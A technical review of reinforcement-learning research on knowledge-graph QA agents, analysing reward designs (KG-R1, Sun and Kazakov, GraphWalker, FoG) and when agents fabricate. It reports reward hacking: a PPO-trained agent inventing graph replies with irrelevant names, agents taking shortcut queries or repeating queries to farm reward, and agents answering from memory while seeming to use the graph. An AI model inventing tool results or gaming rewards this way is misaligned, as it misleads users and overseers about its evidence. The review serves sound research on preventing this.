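But multiplying the step scores favours short paths, since every extra step lowers the product. If both steps of the real Chicago path score 0.8, the product is 0.64, so the one-step path Chicago → governed_from → Springfield would beat it with a score of 0.7.

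The term $w_k$ is meant to correct this by estimating how well the path so far matches the kind of path the question asks for. Chen and colleagues describe both as sequences of types. The Chicago question asks for city → state → city, while the shortcut only goes from city to city. If $w_k$ is 0.95 for the real path and 0.5 for the shortcut, the totals before taking logarithms are 0.61 and 0.35, so the real path ranks higher.

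The total can still rise after a bad step, because $w_k$ increases as the path gets closer to the answer. But if an invented first step is judged 50% safe, that factor of 0.5 stays in the product for the rest of the path.

Chen and colleagues train the scorer on pairs of paths. One path in each pair reaches the right answer without a bad step, and the other contains an error. The scorer learns to score the first higher than the second by a margin, both at the end and at the step where the error first occurs. The comparison at that step should help it catch errors early enough to abandon a path.

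The system uses these scores to guide a search through the graph. Every candidate triple comes from the graph, so the search can follow a spurious path but can't invent one. On medical, legal and CWQ questions, the system improved the rate of finding a right answer among the top-ranked paths by an average of 1.18% over strong baselines. This result doesn't show how the scorer would treat invented triples.

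If a developer used the same scorer to reward an agent's written paths, the test attempt might score well. It goes from a city to a state to a city, so its types match the question as well as the real path's do. Only the risk estimate could lower its score, and the scorer makes that estimate from text without looking anything up. The scorer would need to have learned that this graph uses has_capital and not seat_of_government.

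*DPRM* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) trains a scorer directly on invented paths. Each training pair has a true path from the graph and a false one made with a wrong entity, a wrong relation, or two triples that don't connect. It trains a second scorer on written reasoning in the same way.

Neither scorer needs labels for individual steps. The score of a step is how much more likely the trained model finds it than a reference model does. For the triple $p_t$ that follows the steps $p_{<t}$, this is

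$$r_t = \gamma \log \frac{\pi(p_t \mid p_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p_t \mid p_{<t})},$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\gamma$ sets the scale. (The paper prints a sum over two steps, but its own definition leaves only this one.)

Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and the reference model gives both has_capital and seat_of_government a probability of 0.1 as the step after Illinois. If training raises has_capital to 0.4, that step scores $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. If training lowers seat_of_government, the invented relation, to 0.05, that step scores $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$. But training won't necessarily lower it. If the invented relation is plausible, its probability might rise to 0.2, and the step would then score $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

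Adding these scores over a whole path would bring back risk compensation, since 1.39 more than offsets −0.69. Wang and colleagues' system avoids this when answering questions by generating several candidates at each step and keeping the one with the highest score. It therefore compares a bad triple only with alternatives for the same step. Their abstract reports accuracy improvements of up to 16.6% over 13 other methods.

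One part of the training conflicts with checking whether a path exists in the graph. To give the path scorer more varied examples, Wang and colleagues extract triples from written reasoning and turn them into additional pairs of true and false paths. They say these pairs add relational paths that are absent from the original graph. Some of the "true" paths may therefore be missing from the graph, and the scorer learns to prefer them.

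## What training experiments show about when agents fabricate

Two groups of researchers trained agents on Freebase with the same four queries and described how the training went wrong. In the first study, the agent wrote its own graph replies. The second study covered seven training designs. Its agents lost the output format, stopped relying on the graph, or copied the wrong thing from it, but the researchers reported no invented replies.

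### KG-R1's rewards and ablations

*Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* trains the KG-R1 agent from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, without first showing it worked examples. The agent's four types of query let it follow any path in the graph. But it has at most five turns, so on a three-step path it has to guess at least one relation's name instead of looking it up.

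Each turn can earn three small rewards, each with a weight of 0.5. One is for the correct format, one for a valid query that gets a non-empty result, and one for a properly formatted final answer. The whole attempt then earns a global reward:

$$R_{\text{global}} = \text{F1} + v_{\text{ret}}.$$

F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answers and the official ones. The retrieval reward $v_{\text{ret}}$ is 1 if an official answer appears anywhere in the retrieved information, and 0 otherwise. Training adds the global reward to each turn's reward, then compares each turn's total with the average over all turns in 16 attempts at the same question.

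The retrieval reward gives agents less reason to invent some paths. Suppose an agent looks up only Chicago's county, then invents a path to Springfield. No reply contains Springfield, so the agent doesn't get the point that an honest attempt would. But if it asks for the cities in Illinois, it gets the point because Springfield is on the list, and it can still invent the rest of the path.

These results come from the first of the paper's two versions, which report different numbers. Each run leaves out one part of the method. "Answer retrieved" is the paper's retrieval rate for official answers.

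| Training run | WebQSP: correct | WebQSP: answer retrieved | CWQ: correct | CWQ: answer retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.3% | 76.8% | 69.7% | 51.4% |
| No turn rewards | 76.0% | 68.1% | 52.9% | 44.7% |
| One advantage per attempt instead of per turn | 61.2% | 22.8% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| No retrieval reward | 57.7% | 18.6% | 67.0% | 47.2% |

Removing the turn rewards lowered accuracy by 8.3 points on WebQSP and 16.8 on CWQ, so these rewards helped the agent find right answers. On WebQSP the other two changes lowered accuracy more, although the paper describes this drop as the largest on both question sets.

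The table also gives a rough idea of how often the agent answered without evidence. If the retrieval rate is the share of questions for which a reply contained the answer, then the full method answered at least 18.3% of CWQ questions (69.7 − 51.4) correctly without any reply containing the answer. Without the retrieval reward, the figure is at least 39.1% on WebQSP. These answers probably came from the model's memory, but they are not necessarily fabrications, because the agent may not have claimed that the graph contained them.

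On WebQSP, this minimum was almost the same with turn rewards (7.5%) as without them (7.9%). On CWQ, it was 18.3% with turn rewards and 8.2% without them. The CWQ figures could mean that turn rewards encourage answers without evidence. But these are only lower limits, so the true shares could differ by much less, or the share could even be higher without turn rewards.

### Invented replies in the PPO run

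The researchers also replaced GRPO with PPO. In the first version of the paper, that run crashed and scored 0 on every measure. In the later version, the switch to PPO lowered Hits@1, the share of questions answered correctly, from 82.75% to 59.62% on WebQSP and from 65.31% to 35.66% on CWQ. The researchers attribute the failure to reward hacking, in which the agent wrote text that looked like results from the graph.

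The paper prints only one example of an invented reply and doesn't report how many attempts contained one. In the example, the agent is asked who directed *Inception*. It sends a query, then invents a reply listing Christopher Nolan, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Albert Einstein and Michael Jordan. Its answer names Nolan as the director and the other four as co-directors.

The example illustrates the behaviour the researchers describe, but it looks simplified for print and may not be an exact transcript. In Freebase, the relation film.film.directed_by leads from a film to its director, so Nolan is the tail. The printed query looks up heads, meaning anything that *Inception* directed, and by the paper's definition it should return nothing. Yet the same query returns Nolan in the "normal" run printed beside it. The query also puts the relation before the entity, the reverse of the order in the agent's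 instructions.

The PPO run also differed from the main run in a second way. According to the appendix, the researchers set the weight of the turn rewards to 0. Their runs therefore fill only three of the four possible combinations:

| | With turn rewards | Without turn rewards |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Best overall results | Lower accuracy, no invented replies reported |
| PPO with a learned critic | No run reported | Invented replies reported |

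The training run with the clearest published case of fabrication had no turn rewards, so the agent can't have invented replies to earn them. This case therefore doesn't show whether step rewards cause fabrication, since a PPO run with turn rewards might have produced more invented replies or fewer.

The paper attributes the problem to the critic, which processes text and can't distinguish a genuine reply from an invented one. Suppose it predicts a reward of 0.8 before a reply and 1.5 after any reply that contains a name. If training counts that increase as progress, the invented reply gets an advantage of +0.7, even if the final answer is wrong.

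This explanation works only if the advantage uses the critic's later predictions. In the simplest form of PPO, the advantage uses only the prediction made before the reply. A mistake in that prediction shifts the advantage of a real reply and an invented one by the same amount, so it adds noise without favouring the invented reply. PPO programs can use either form or a blend, and the paper specifies only that the run used its training software's default settings.

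Another possible explanation, which doesn't require a confused critic, is that the reward program treated the invented reply as a real one. In the *Inception* example, one of the five names is right, so F1 is 1/3. If the program found Nolan in the invented reply, the retrieval reward would add 1, bringing the total to 1.33. An honest attempt scores 2 if it succeeds, but 0 if it finds nothing and the answer is wrong. An agent that often fails to find the answer would therefore score higher on average by writing a long list of names.

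The paper defines the retrieval reward over the information retrieved by the queries that ran, which suggests that the reward program uses the server's replies, but it doesn't explain how the program collects them. The README in the public code repository, *KG-R1*, shows the replies between information markers in the same transcript as the model's text. A reward program could read them from there, but the README doesn't establish that this one does. The README also gives different query markers from the paper, so the public reward code may not match the version used for the PPO run.

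The two explanations need different fixes. If the critic is at fault, switching to GRPO should help. If the reward program reads the transcript, training with GRPO would still reward invented replies, and the program needs to read the server's log instead. In either case, the model could write the invented reply only because it kept generating text past the end of its query, and the software can prevent this by stopping generation there.

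### Seven training designs with a less helpful server

In *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) used the same four queries but removed much of the help that KG-R1's server gives. Their server returns an empty list instead of an error message, whether the entity, the relation or both are wrong.

The training runs used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CWQ with GRPO, which has no learned critic. The model first learned the query format from 5,000 example runs that a program built from the gold paths. After this preparation, it used nearly all of its five queries per question but gave the exact official answer only 0.1% of the time.

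Sun and Kazakov count an answer as grounded if it matches the official answer exactly and contains an entity that a query returned. The table shows how each design did on 3,531 test questions, with Sun and Kazakov's labels in brackets.

| Training design | Exact answers | Grounded answers | Queries per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (R-binary) | 0.0% | Not given | 0–1 |
| Answer only, settings from an earlier search agent (R-binary-SR) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
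| Answer and steps (R-stepwise) | 32.5% | 0.03% | 1.0 |
| Answer and query types (R-toolverbs), step 100 | 32.2% | 3.03% | 2.3 |
| Answer and query types, stronger tether (R-toolverbs·KL) | 38.4% | 3.77% | 3.0 |
| Answer, query types and quoted entities (R-selfV), step 250 | 39.5% | 9.57% | 3.0 |
| The R-selfV run, step 300 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0 |
| Self-distillation | 40.0% | 5.81% | 3.0 |

The tether is a penalty for moving too far from the model that training started with. Some designs also changed the tether or the starting model, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of each reward.

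Both runs that rewarded only the answer ended with no outputs in the required format. Sun and Kazakov think right answers were too rare early in training for the model to learn from them. In the second of these runs, the model sent no queries, yet its text contained the official answer for 36.45% of questions. The model could still produce many of the answers, but no longer in a form that the program could score.

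The query-type reward, which credits the agent for using all four kinds of query and getting non-empty replies, worked at first but then failed in a different way. By step 150, the model had begun writing queries inside its reasoning, and by step 200, the software could no longer recognise them. By step 250, the model was stuck repeating itself. Making the tether five times stronger kept the run stable until at least step 400.

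### One query, then an answer from memory

The R-stepwise run is the most relevant to step rewards. It gave equal weight to a right answer, correct query syntax, use of at least one relation from the gold path, and similarity between the model's reasoning and the query that followed.

The trained agent sent one query per question, always `get_tail_relations`. On the Chicago question, it would query the relations that leave Chicago and then answer Springfield from memory. It would earn the rewards for the answer and the syntax, and probably most of the reward for matching its reasoning, but nothing for using a gold relation, because this kind of query doesn't name one.

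Of the agent's 1,137 correct answers, only one was grounded. In another test, Sun and Kazakov gave the agent 16 attempts at each of 500 questions, with and without access to the graph. Its solve rate was 0.4 points lower with the graph. In the same test, graph access raised the solve rate by 14.2 points for the query-type reward and by 11.4 points for the version with the stronger tether.

Sun and Kazakov point out that `get_tail_relations` is the only query that never comes back empty. That can't be the whole explanation, because none of the four rewards, as they define them, depends on whether the reply is empty. The agent also missed the reward for using a gold relation. Perhaps it rarely guessed the names of gold relations correctly at first, and one simple query was the safest way to get the syntax reward.

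This run shows that an agent can earn step rewards while avoiding the graph, but it doesn't show that the agent fabricated anything. A statement such as "the graph lists Springfield as the capital" would be a false account of what the agent had retrieved, but Sun and Kazakov didn't measure how often it made such claims. The run also doesn't show that step rewards in general lead to avoidance, since the query-type reward is also a step reward and produced about a hundred times as many grounded answers.

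### A reward for quoting the graph

The R-selfV reward was an attempt to make the agent use what it retrieved. It gives half its weight to the query types, a quarter to the answer and a quarter to

$$r_{\text{retrv}} = \frac{\text{queries that returned an entity quoted in the answer}}{\text{all queries}}.$$

This term can be computed without an official answer, because the program only compares the agent's answer with the replies. Training started from the R-toolverbs·KL model at step 400. Over the next 250 steps, grounded answers rose from 3.77% to 9.57%, while the agent kept sending three queries per question. Within the next 50 steps, exact and grounded answers fell to zero and the agent dropped to one query per question. The same collapse happened in all four runs with different random seeds.

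Sun and Kazakov attribute this to a shortcut the agent discovered. An agent that follows the full Chicago path sends four queries, and only the last returns Springfield, so the retrieval term $r_{\text{retrv}}$ is 1/4. If it instead asks only for Chicago's county and answers "Cook County", the answer is wrong but $r_{\text{retrv}}$ is 1/1, four times as high.

Their measurements partly fit this. The total reward was highest at step 300, when exact answers had already fallen to zero, but $r_{\text{retrv}}$ averaged only about 0.51 then. With one query per question, each attempt scores either 0 or 1, so only about half of the answers quoted a returned entity. By step 400 the average had fallen to about 0.09, so the agent had mostly stopped using the shortcut too. The shortcut may have started the collapse, but something else must have made the agent deteriorate further.

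The best evidence for the shortcut comes from a follow-up experiment in which Sun and Kazakov gave the retrieval reward only if an attempt included at least two different queries with non-empty replies. In three runs, the agent kept sending three queries per question, and the collapse didn't occur at its usual time. These runs ended at steps 300, 350 and 400 and used only 200 test questions, so they don't rule out a later collapse.

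None of this is fabrication either. An agent that copies Cook County from a real reply has evidence for the triple, even though its answer is wrong. It is using the graph to earn a reward instead of to answer the question.

### Invented relation names

The queries are the closest thing to invention in the study. Sun and Kazakov examined 818 failed attempts by the self-distilled agent in which the replies were empty or unrelated to the gold path. In 70.4% of them, the first query had a relation name at most one edit away from a gold relation, such as one wrong letter. In another 18.7%, the first query had the right entity but a different relation.

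If those names don't exist in the graph, they are bad guesses rather than fabrications. "At most one edit" may also include exact matches, so the 70.4% may not all be misspellings.

Correcting the names in the agent's queries hardly helped. When Sun and Kazakov replaced the relations with those from the gold path, exact answers rose by only 0.20 points. Replacing the entities instead raised them by 0.42 points. Either the agent often got both the relation and the entity wrong, or it failed to combine several correct queries into a path.

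### Training on the agent's own successes

The final design used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own successful attempts. Sun and Kazakov had the R-toolverbs·KL model answer the training questions and kept 14,082 attempts that met three conditions:

- The answer matched the official one exactly.
- At least one query returned an entity that appeared in the answer.
- The answer was in the required format.

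They trained the original Qwen model on these attempts, then applied reinforcement learning with the query-type reward. The main run gave 40.0% exact answers, and four runs averaged 40.21%, with no collapse. Leaving out the 5,000 example runs made little difference. When they skipped the successful attempts and continued training from the R-toolverbs·KL model, exact answers reached 39.4%. Grounded answers reached 4.59%, compared with 5.81% after self-distillation. The gain from self-distillation is therefore small, and its main advantage over R-selfV is that the result lasted.

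Attempts that passed the filter made up 50.9% of the training set, which is puzzling because the same model gave grounded answers to only 3.77% of test questions. The model may have memorized the training questions, or the filter may have been looser than the test measure. If the model memorized the questions, many of the "successful" attempts could be remembered answers with a matching query added.

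The measure of grounded answers also seems to miss some use of the graph. On 200 questions, the self-distilled agent answered 38.4% correctly per attempt with access to the graph and 26.4% without it. This 12-point difference is about twice the 5.81% that counted as grounded. Some of it could arise because removing the graph disrupts an agent that had learned to expect replies. But an agent could also use a reply without quoting an entity from it, for example to rule out a wrong answer. Sun and Kazakov are therefore making a presumption when they classify a correct answer as coming from memory.

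Neither this study nor the KG-R1 paper compares the triples in the agent's explanations with the graph. None of the training studies described so far measures how often an agent fabricates with and without step rewards, so the evidence about what leads agents to fabricate is indirect.

### A learned critic

The critic may have caused the invented replies, since the only run reported to have them used a critic. But the researchers don't describe a systematic search for invented replies in any run, so a few could have gone unnoticed under GRPO, which doesn't use a critic.

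GRPO doesn't guarantee stable training. When the KG-R1 researchers switched to a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO training collapsed after about 350 steps on WebQSP and 200 on CWQ. Sun and Kazakov also saw several collapses when training without a critic. A critic may make invented replies more likely, but the PPO run alone isn't enough evidence for this because the reward program could have caused the same behaviour.

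### Rewards and measurements that read the transcript

Neither study compares rewards computed from the server's log with rewards computed from the transcript, so the argument against using the transcript is based only on reasoning about the mechanism. The more often an agent writes invented replies by chance, the sooner it would learn that they earn rewards.

Invented replies can also affect the measurements. Sun and Kazakov classify attempts with a program that divides the transcript into reasoning, queries, replies and answers. If an invented reply got into the transcript, the program could count an answer copied from it as grounded. Their software seems to insert each real reply before the model continues, which makes this less likely.

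Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of replies can also cause problems when an agent is rewarded for quoting them. When Sun and Kazakov replaced empty lists with explanations of the error, the R-selfV agent still collapsed. They note that the agent could also earn a reward by quoting these explanations.

### Empty replies without an explanation

Sun and Kazakov consider silent failure one of four "channels" through which an interface makes learning harder. The others are unfamiliar names and codes, the need to carry entity codes from one query to the next, and the model's lack of earlier practice with Freebase. They sorted 2,119 errors made by the self-distilled agent into these channels and assigned 55.2% to silent failure. They used fixed rules to sort the errors, so the result shows what the errors looked like but not what caused them. Sun and Kazakov present the channels as a way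 to organise their findings.

The invented replies occurred with KG-R1's server, which returns explanatory error messages, while Sun and Kazakov reported none with their server, which returns an empty list when a query fails. The two studies therefore don't fit the pattern that seems plausible, in which an agent that gets only empty lists starts to invent results.

Clearer error messages didn't stop R-selfV from collapsing in either of two runs, and exact answers had reached zero by step 150. The messages did raise the best score with the query-type reward from 34.0% to 37.0% and 36.5%. On 200 questions, that is a gain of five or six answers, which could be chance.

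GPT-4o's behaviour is also evidence that silence alone isn't enough to cause fabrication. Sun and Kazakov gave it the same four queries and five worked examples, without any training on the task. Its answer contained the official one for only 6.2% of 500 questions. In about 78% of its attempts on a subset of 200, it said it couldn't retrieve something. It mostly admitted failure instead of making up a result. However, nothing in its setup rewarded a guess, whereas an agent in training can gain from guessing and loses nothing if it's wrong.

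### Opaque identifiers

A model can invent a meaning for a code that has no obvious one, as when a KG-R1 agent made up documentation for a Wikidata relation. The invented *Inception* reply, however, uses ordinary names and no identifiers, whereas the genuine reply includes an identifier after Nolan's name. Names are easy to invent, but an invented code is unlikely to match the entity it is supposed to represent. Opaque identifiers could therefore make invented replies easier to detect but the graph harder to use.

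Sun and Kazakov's study is a weaker test of this than it appears. They describe every entity as an opaque code, but they count an answer as grounded only if it contains a returned entity and matches the official answer. The official CWQ answers are usually names, so either some replies must have contained readable names or the software must have translated the codes. They also didn't run the same questions with readable names throughout, which they identify as a more direct test.

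### Weak starting skill

A model that rarely succeeds with honest queries earns little reward for sending them. This could explain why Sun and Kazakov's answer-only runs failed, and why training on successful attempts gave a stable result. Their Llama-3.1-8B agent also almost stopped querying the graph. It used queries in 44.4% of attempts after initial training on examples, but in only 0.1% after 50 steps of reinforcement learning. Its accuracy still rose from 28.4% to 32.7% over the same period.

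A weak starting agent seems to make training more fragile, but it doesn't determine the outcome. The reward and the training method affect which failure follows. KG-R1 began from a smaller model without worked examples, and its training with GRPO was stable in three runs with different random seeds. The same model produced the invented replies when trained with PPO. Sun and Kazakov's R-stepwise and R-toolverbs runs also shared a starting model but failed in different ways.

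### Questions answerable from memory

There is strong evidence that agents avoid the graph when they can answer without it. The R-stepwise agent got 32.5% of CWQ questions right with almost no grounded answers. Sun and Kazakov also looked at 2,556 questions that the original Qwen model had failed in ten attempts each. The R-stepwise agent answered 18.27% of these correctly, but only 0.04% with a grounded answer. Ten failed attempts before training therefore do not show that a question requires the graph.

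This makes it easy for an agent to earn the answer reward with an invented path, but the studies show only that agents answered from memory, not that they attributed those answers to the graph. Memory also doesn't fully explain the *Inception* example. A model that knew the director could have written a convincing reply with only Nolan's name, but this one added four people who had nothing to do with the film.

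## Training agents to rely on what the graph returned

Four changes to training should make an agent rely more on the graph: excluding the server's text from the loss, teaching the agent to query before reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the evidence it retrieves, and penalizing steps the graph doesn't contain. Researchers have tried all four, but they mostly measured accuracy or retrieval, so the case that these changes reduce fabrication still depends largely on reasoning about how they work.

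### Keeping the server's replies out of the loss

If the training program treats the whole trajectory as the model's output, every successful attempt also makes the model more likely to write the server's replies itself.

To prevent this, the program gives each token $x_j$ a mask value $m_j$, which is 1 if the model wrote the token and 0 if the server did. In simplified form, training then maximizes

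$$\frac{\sum_j m_j\, A_j \log \pi(x_j \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_j m_j},$$

where $A_j$ is the token's advantage. The model still reads the reply and can use it, but training no longer teaches the model to produce it.

The practice of masking retrieved content comes from agents that search text. *Search-R1* (2025) found that training Qwen2.5-7B with the mask was more stable than training without it and produced an agent that consistently did better. *R1-Searcher* (2025) also masks retrieved documents, because the model is not supposed to generate them. *MaskSearch* (2025) does so in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These results don't show whether a model invents fewer replies when trained with the mask, so that benefit is an inference from the formula.

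The mask should depend on whether the model or the server produced a token, not on the token's position. *R1-Searcher* locates documents by the markers around them. If a model wrote its own reply between such markers, this kind of mask would cover that reply too, and a negative advantage could never make the invented reply less likely. The software can avoid this problem by preventing the model from opening a reply. Otherwise, it needs to record which tokens the server sent.

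Masking also doesn't cover what the model writes about a reply. *R-Search* (2025) masks the documents but trains the model on the "evidence" it writes from them, to teach it to select and combine facts. But if an attempt scores well, training reinforces a misquoted fact as strongly as an accurate one, unless the reward includes a check for accuracy.

That check should use the server's log, because a reward program that collects replies from the transcript may reward replies that the model invented. It should also count only the triples that reached the model, so that an agent earns nothing for those the software cut off. *Clearing the FoG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) limits each reply to 1,024 tokens, so the model may never see the end of a long list.

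### Teaching the agent to query first

GRPO can't learn from a group of attempts that all fail, because they all get the same reward, so their advantages are zero. If the reward depends only on the answer, an agent therefore needs to be able to answer some questions correctly before training starts.

Two of the studies started from very different accuracies. Sun and Kazakov's model gave the exact answer 0.1% of the time before their answer-only runs, which collapsed. Xu and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B agent, with no training on the task, scored 40.7% on CWQ in GraphWalker's setup. If all questions were equally hard and a group had eight attempts, the chance of at least one right answer would be $1 - 0.999^8 \approx 0.8\%$ in the first case and $1 - 0.593^8 \approx 98.5\%$ in the second. This may be why the same kind of reward failed in one study and worked in the other.

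GraphWalker's agent learns from example runs in two stages. For the first stage, software replays random walks through Freebase as series of queries, so the replies in the examples come from the graph. GPT-4o-mini writes the reasoning before each query. The resulting 14,855 runs contain chains of two to five steps and pairs of paths that meet at one entity.

The second stage uses about 6,000 CWQ questions that GPT-4o-mini answered by querying the graph itself. These runs include unhelpful replies and dead ends that the agent backs out of, but they all end in a correct answer that had appeared in one of the graph's replies. At the prices Xu and colleagues report, the GPT-4o-mini calls for both stages cost about $215 in total.

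Reinforcement learning then uses a reward of 1 for an exact answer and 0 otherwise. The table shows the effect of leaving out each part.

| Training | CWQ: exact answers | WebQSP: exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages, then reinforcement learning | 79.6% | 91.5% |
| Without the random-walk stage | 75.2% | 85.7% |
| Without the stage on recovering from errors | 72.3% | 80.8% |
| Without either stage | 70.6% | 79.8% |
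| Both sets of examples mixed into one stage | 70.2% | 80.1% |
| Both stages, no reinforcement learning | 68.3% | 82.0% |

Training on examples of error recovery helped more than training on random walks, with less than half as many examples. The version trained on a mix of the two sets did no better than one trained on no examples, and worse than versions trained on either set alone. Xu and colleagues take this as proof that the order matters, but something other than the order may have gone wrong in that run.

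After reinforcement learning, the agent sent more queries per question and recovered from errors more often. So an answer-only reward doesn't necessarily teach an agent to avoid the graph. The examples only partly explain this, since an agent trained without them still reached 70.6% on CWQ. GraphWalker's server also makes querying easier by returning complete triples and a ranked list of relations.

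*KBQA-R1* uses "referenced rejection sampling" to address the shortage of good example runs. In ordinary rejection sampling, a model attempts each training question and the researchers keep the successful attempts. In the referenced version, the software first splits the question's official query into single actions. At each turn, it shows the model the next correct action, and the model writes the reasoning that leads to it. The software keeps attempts that have an F1 above 0.9 and the right format, then deletes the hints before training.

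When Qwen2.5-72B wrote the examples, the hints raised the share of usable attempts from 38.3% to 51.4% on WebQSP and from 39.3% to 67.0% on GrailQA. The final agent, a Llama-3.1-8B trained with GRPO after learning from these examples, reached an F1 of 83.4 on WebQSP and 86.1 on GrailQA. It reached 78.9 and 78.3 with examples from ordinary rejection sampling, and 75.2 and 75.1 with no examples. The hints produced more examples as well as different ones, so it isn't clear whether quality or quantity explains the higher scores.

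Deleting the hints can teach the model to guess. Suppose the model is given a hint to follow has_capital from Illinois before any reply has listed that relation. Without the hint, the example shows an agent naming the right relation for no visible reason. GraphWalker's examples have less of this problem because the agent always asks for an entity's relations before it picks one.

KBQA-R1's agent got better at naming relations during reinforcement learning. On WebQSP, the similarity between the relation it proposed and the closest real one rose from about 0.94 to 0.98. But without the software that matches and rejects relation names, F1 fell from 83.4 to 64.1, so training had not removed the need for that software.

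### Correct, reached and supported answers

Good example runs get the agent to send queries, but a reward for the answer still pays an agent that stops halfway and fills in the rest from memory. Sun and colleagues designed FoG, a training method for graph agents, to close this gap. They distinguish three levels of success:

- An answer is correct if it matches the official one.
- It is reached if the official answer is among the entities the graph returned.
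- It is supported if the question's formal query, run on nothing but the retrieved triples, returns the official answer.

On the Chicago question, an agent that answers Springfield without querying the graph is correct but has not reached the answer. An agent that queries the graph for the cities in Illinois reaches Springfield, because the name is in the results. Its answer still has no support, because it never retrieved the has_capital triple that the formal query needs. The answer has support only if the agent retrieved both (Chicago, located_in_state, Illinois) and (Illinois, has_capital, Springfield).

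To reward an agent for supporting its answers with triples from the graph, a trainer has to know which triples each question needs. Finding them for an existing question takes a lot of work. For one test set, Sun and colleagues used software to list the candidate paths between each question's entities and its answer, then had a language model judge each path. Human annotators also judged 200 of these paths, and the model's verdicts matched theirs 93% of the time.

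For training, they avoid the search by building the question and its evidence together. A language model (Kimi-K2) starts from an answer, such as Springfield, and writes a one-step question, "What is the capital of Illinois?" The supporting triple is (Illinois, has_capital, Springfield). The model then picks an entity in the question and replaces it with a description that has to be resolved first. "Illinois" becomes "the state in which Chicago lies", and the evidence now includes (Chicago, located_in_state, Illinois). Another round would replace "Chicago" in the same way.

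The evidence is still enough after each round because the old triples lead from Illinois to Springfield, the new one leads to Illinois, and adding triples never removes a result from a query of this type. But adding them may produce more results, so the software runs each finished query on Wikidata and discards questions with too many answers.

It also discards questions that contain an unnecessary clue. "What is the capital of the state in the United States in which Chicago lies?" mentions both the United States and Chicago, but Chicago alone leads to the same answer. An agent could answer without retrieving the triple about the country, so rewarding it for retrieving that triple would reward irrelevant work. In a check of 200 questions, 1.5% contained a shortcut that this filter had missed.

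Sun and colleagues describe the resulting reward as coming at no extra cost, but that leaves out the work of generating the questions. They started from 20,000 entities, of which 6,588 led to a usable question, and made 115,184 calls to the language model, or about 17.5 per question. A judge would also need a call for every attempt during training, while these questions can be reused with any number of agents. But trainers who need agents to answer real users' questions can't build those questions backwards from the answers.

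### Paying for retrieved triples

FoG rewards evidence coverage, computed from the gold triples:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{|\text{retrieved triples} \cap \text{gold triples}|}{|\text{gold triples}|}.$$

The reward resembles the coverage formulas that count words in the model's reasoning, but the model can't raise it through what it writes, and triples it recalls from memory do not count toward it.

The reward goes to the turn that first retrieved a triple. In the four-query run on the Chicago question, the second query returns Illinois and earns 1/2, and the fourth returns Springfield and earns the other 1/2. Repeating either query earns nothing more.

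Each turn's total also includes 0.5 for a valid action, plus an outcome reward that is the same for every turn in the attempt. The outcome reward is 0.7 times the answer's F1, plus 0.3 if the answer was reached. The five turns of the honest run, counting the final answer as a turn, score 1.5, 2, 1.5, 2 and 1.5. Training compares each turn's score with the average over all turns in four attempts at the question.

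Suppose all four attempts follow the same honest path. The average is then 1.7, so the two turns that retrieved evidence have an advantage of about +1.22, while the two that looked up relation names and the one that gave the answer have −0.82. Because FoG gives a turn no credit for evidence that a later turn retrieves, training would discourage the lookups, without which the agent has to guess the relation names.

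Sun and colleagues report that the number of turns fell during training while rewards rose, and conclude that the agent learned to retrieve more precisely. The same pattern would appear if the agent were skipping lookups. Comparing how many queries name a nonexistent relation before and after training would help separate the two explanations.

### What FoG's agents retrieved

GTSQA pairs questions about Wikidata with gold triples, which makes it the clearest test of coverage. Plan-on-Graph (PoG) and Think-on-Graph use prompts to guide GPT-4o-mini without further training. All the other agents in the table are versions of Qwen3-4B.

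| Agent | Correct | Answer reached | Gold triples retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoG | 39.33% | 35.70% | 25.38% |
| Think-on-Graph | 42.36% | 50.99% | 37.34% |
| KG-R1, retrained on Wikidata | 47.73% | 61.41% | 54.05% |
| FoG, example runs only | 46.19% | 58.47% | 49.85% |
| FoG without the coverage reward | 46.97% | 61.02% | 51.43% |
| FoG with a judge's score instead | 48.25% | 62.24% | 53.36% |
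| Full FoG | 50.52% | 65.34% | 58.64% |

PoG answered more questions correctly than it reached answers for in the graph. The difference is 3.63% of the questions, so even if PoG answered correctly whenever it reached the answer, at least 9.2% of its correct answers never appeared in the graph's replies.

One of its runs shows what such an agent writes. The question is which airline has the Embraer 195 in its fleet and is based at the airport named after Margaret Kenyatta's father. PoG retrieved one triple, linking the aircraft to Kenya Airways. It then stated that the airline is based at Jomo Kenyatta International Airport and that the airport is named after her father. Both statements are true and both triples are in Wikidata, but PoG had retrieved neither. FoG's agent found all four links in nine queries. Five of those queries only looked up relation names, the kind of turn that its reward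 undervalues.

The coverage reward changed what the agent retrieved. Reinforcement learning without it raised coverage by only 1.58 points over the example runs, and adding it raised coverage by another 7.21. Adding a judge's score of the reasoning instead raised coverage by 1.93. These figures are averages over three training runs with similar results. The judge's score probably helped less because an agent can write convincing reasoning without making another query.

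Even so, full FoG failed to retrieve about 41% of the gold triples. On at least 14.8% of the questions, the agent gave a wrong answer even though the graph had returned the right one.

One experiment changed only which turns earn the coverage reward. When the agent earned it every time a query returned a gold triple, rather than only the first time, the share of queries that fetched a gold triple it already had rose from 8.6% to 29.4%. Coverage fell from 58.64% to 52.21%, barely above the result with no coverage reward. On the Chicago question, this rule would give an agent a reward of 5 for sending the same successful query ten times, but only 1 for retrieving both triples once. When the last turn received the whole coverage reward, repeat queries made up 11.8% of the total and coverage was 54.29%.

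A flaw in a step reward's formula led a trained graph agent to repeat queries pointlessly because doing so earned reward. Repeating queries is not fabrication, but this result makes it more plausible that agents would also learn to invent text if that increased their reward.

An agent trained only on Wikidata also improved on WebQSP, which uses Freebase, answering 77.2% of questions correctly, compared with 71.6% after the example runs alone. Sun and colleagues suggest that the agent learned a habit of retrieving evidence, not just one graph's relations, but they give no coverage figure for this test.

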